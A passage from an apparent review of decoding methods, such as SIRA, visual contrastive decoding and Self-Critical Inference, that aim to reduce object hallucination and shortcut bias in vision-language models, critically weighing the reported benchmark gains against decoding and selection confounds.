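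*CONCOR* also found that all five methods it examined made captions more descriptive, a side effect that may explain some of the poor caption results. When the researchers gave a model the start of a caption with extra descriptive words but no extra objects, the share of continuations with an invented object rose from 20.00% to 31.67%. A method could therefore correct one word and still make later errors more likely.

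Qin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Really Need External Tools to Mitigate Hallucinations?*, try to build a better reference. They argue that noisy pictures are unlike anything the model normally sees, so F − B mixes the picture's contribution with the effects of the noise. Their method, SIRA, works inside the model:

1. Run the early layers once, with the picture and the text together.
2. Continue through the later layers in two branches. In one of them, block all attention to the picture.
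3. Combine the two outputs with the usual formula at α = 0.5, and take the most likely word without a plausibility constraint.

Because the branches share the early layers, SIRA takes about 1.5 times as long as ordinary decoding, compared with 2.1 times for visual contrastive decoding. Qin and colleagues report that SIRA raises accuracy on POPE by an average of 5.4 points for Qwen2.5-VL and 4.9 for LLaVA-v1.5.

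They also reply to the objection about "yes" answers. LLaVA already says "yes" to more than half of the adversarial GQA questions, so simply saying "yes" more often should lower its accuracy. SIRA raises the share of "yes" answers from 54.1% to 58.3%, but it also raises accuracy from 75.1% to 79.6%.

This reply doesn't address the other objection, about decoding. The starting figures of 75.1% accuracy and 54.1% "yes" answers match those Yin and colleagues report for LLaVA-v1.5-7B with sampling. SIRA decodes greedily, and on these questions they report 80.9% accuracy with plain greedy decoding, which is higher than SIRA's. The switch to greedy decoding could therefore account for the whole gain.

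Some of the other gains come with more hallucinations. On the adversarial A-OKVQA questions, SIRA raises Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy from 80.4% to 83.6% because the model recognises more of the objects that are present. But the model also reports 22.7% of the absent objects as present, up from 16.2%.

SIRA's caption results are more promising. With SIRA, the share of LLaVA's longer captions with an invented object falls from 50.6% to 43.6%. The starting figure is close to the 50.0% that the July 2026 study found for greedy decoding, so a change of decoding method is less likely to explain the drop. On AMBER, another captioning test, SIRA lowers the share of LLaVA's responses with hallucinations from 33.7% to 21.6%. The captions also cover more of the picture's contents (53.7%, up from 50.7%), so the model isn't avoiding errors simply by mentioning less.

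### Selecting a model's own errors

POPE covers only one kind of question. Tang and colleagues test subtraction on six broader benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice. They also extend it to several runs in a method they call Self-Critical Inference. The extra runs use different damaged pictures, such as a noisy one and a black one, and different wordings of the same prompt. The method averages the outputs for the damaged pictures and subtracts the average. It takes each word's highest logit across the prompts, so that the answer depends less on the wording.

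They also collect each model's "bias errors", questions where it gives the same wrong answer with the real picture as with the damaged ones. LLaVA-NeXT, a newer version of LLaVA, has 2,155 of these among 13,251 test questions. The table compares results on these errors with results on the full benchmarks. Plain subtraction means F − B with the plausibility constraint.

| LLaVA-NeXT, accuracy (%) | Its own bias errors | All six benchmarks |
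|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.00 | 70.46 |
| Plain subtraction | 14.66 | 70.42 |
| Visual contrastive decoding | 14.71 | 70.66 |
| Self-Critical Inference, five runs | 26.08 | 70.79 |
| Self-Critical Inference, seven runs | 27.01 | not reported |

The uncorrected model scores zero on its bias errors because the set contains only questions it gets wrong and greedy decoding repeats the same answers. Any method that changes some answers can only improve on that. Hard, the fact-checking test made up of a claim-only model's mistakes, has the same weakness, but this set is made up of the tested model's own mistakes. On the multiple-choice questions in the set, seven runs reach 24.86%. Random guessing would get about 25%, and guessing among the options the model hadn't chosen would get about a third.

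Accuracy on the full benchmarks also reflects the correct answers that a method makes wrong. Correcting 14.66% of the 2,155 errors would raise overall accuracy by 2.4 points if all the correct answers stayed correct, but plain subtraction slightly lowers it. Five runs gain a third of a point, or about 44 questions.

The two columns also use different settings. Tang and colleagues set β to 0.3 for the bias errors and 0.8 for the full benchmarks, where they expect less bias. On a yes/no question, plain subtraction can change the answer only if the model's first choice has a probability below 77% at β = 0.3, or below 56% at β = 0.8. The method therefore corrects many bias errors under a much looser limit than the one used for the full benchmarks.

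The constraint seems necessary. On the validation data, Self-Critical Inference with five runs lowered the accuracy of another model, Qwen2-VL, from 81.12% to 68.93% without the constraint, but only to 81.03% with it. On the full test data, five runs with the constraint raised Qwen2-VL's accuracy from 80.58% to 80.98%. Some of that gain may come from the constraint making sampling more like greedy decoding, since the uncorrected Qwen2-VL samples its answers.

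Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their gains may be tailored to the selected errors, so they also test each model on questions selected with the other model. This test uses a larger set, which adds questions where rewording the prompt changes the answer.

| Accuracy (%) | No correction | Five runs | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT on its own set | 18.75 | 34.19 | 15.44 |
| Qwen2-VL on LLaVA-NeXT's set | 60.31 | 62.78 | 2.47 |
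| Qwen2-VL on its own set | 14.52 | 29.50 | 14.98 |
| LLaVA-NeXT on Qwen2-VL's set | 32.86 | 36.56 | 3.70 |

Most of the gain disappears when the questions come from the other model. The remaining gain still somewhat overstates the benefit, because the two models get some of the same questions wrong. LLaVA-NeXT correctly answers only 32.86% of Qwen2-VL's set, compared with 70.46% of all the questions, so a correction can fix many errors while putting few correct answers at risk.

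Whether subtraction is worth using seems to depend on the task. Visual contrastive decoding raises LLaVA-NeXT's accuracy from 51.53% to 54.31% on ViLP, which tests whether models rely on language habits instead of the picture, but lowers it from 79.57% to 78.09% on MME, a broad set of yes/no questions. Qwen2-VL similarly gains 1.4 points on ViLP and loses 1.5 on MME.

### Subtracting both the text and the picture

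Visual contrastive decoding assumes that the shortcut is in the language. The 2025 method by Wu and colleagues for sarcasm and sentiment also targets shortcuts in pictures. In their sarcasm data, the word "weather" and pictures of ceramic mugs occur unusually often in sarcastic posts. They hide the meaningful parts of the text or picture and subtract the model's outputs for the incidental context that remains. This is more careful than removing one input completely, since it aims to keep useful information out of the subtracted term. However, it relies on the model to identify which parts matter, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that mistakes in doing so carry over into the correction.

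For a Qwen2-VL model with no training on the task, the subtraction raised accuracy from 71.94% to 73.22% on sarcasm and from 67.95% to 69.12% on sentiment. After fine-tuning, it raised accuracy from 86.74% to 87.68% on sarcasm and from 69.79% to 71.46% on sentiment. On sentiment, though, the average F1 across the classes fell from 61.15 to 60.68, so the rarer classes probably didn't benefit.

Wu and colleagues also tried using the incidental context during training. They taught the model to give a wrong label when it saw only that context, then used it without subtraction. This did better on sarcasm (88.13%) and worse on sentiment (70.79%). It needs one run per prediction, whereas subtraction needs three. The test posts come from the same datasets as the training posts, so neither result shows how the methods would perform where "weather" no longer signals sarcasm.
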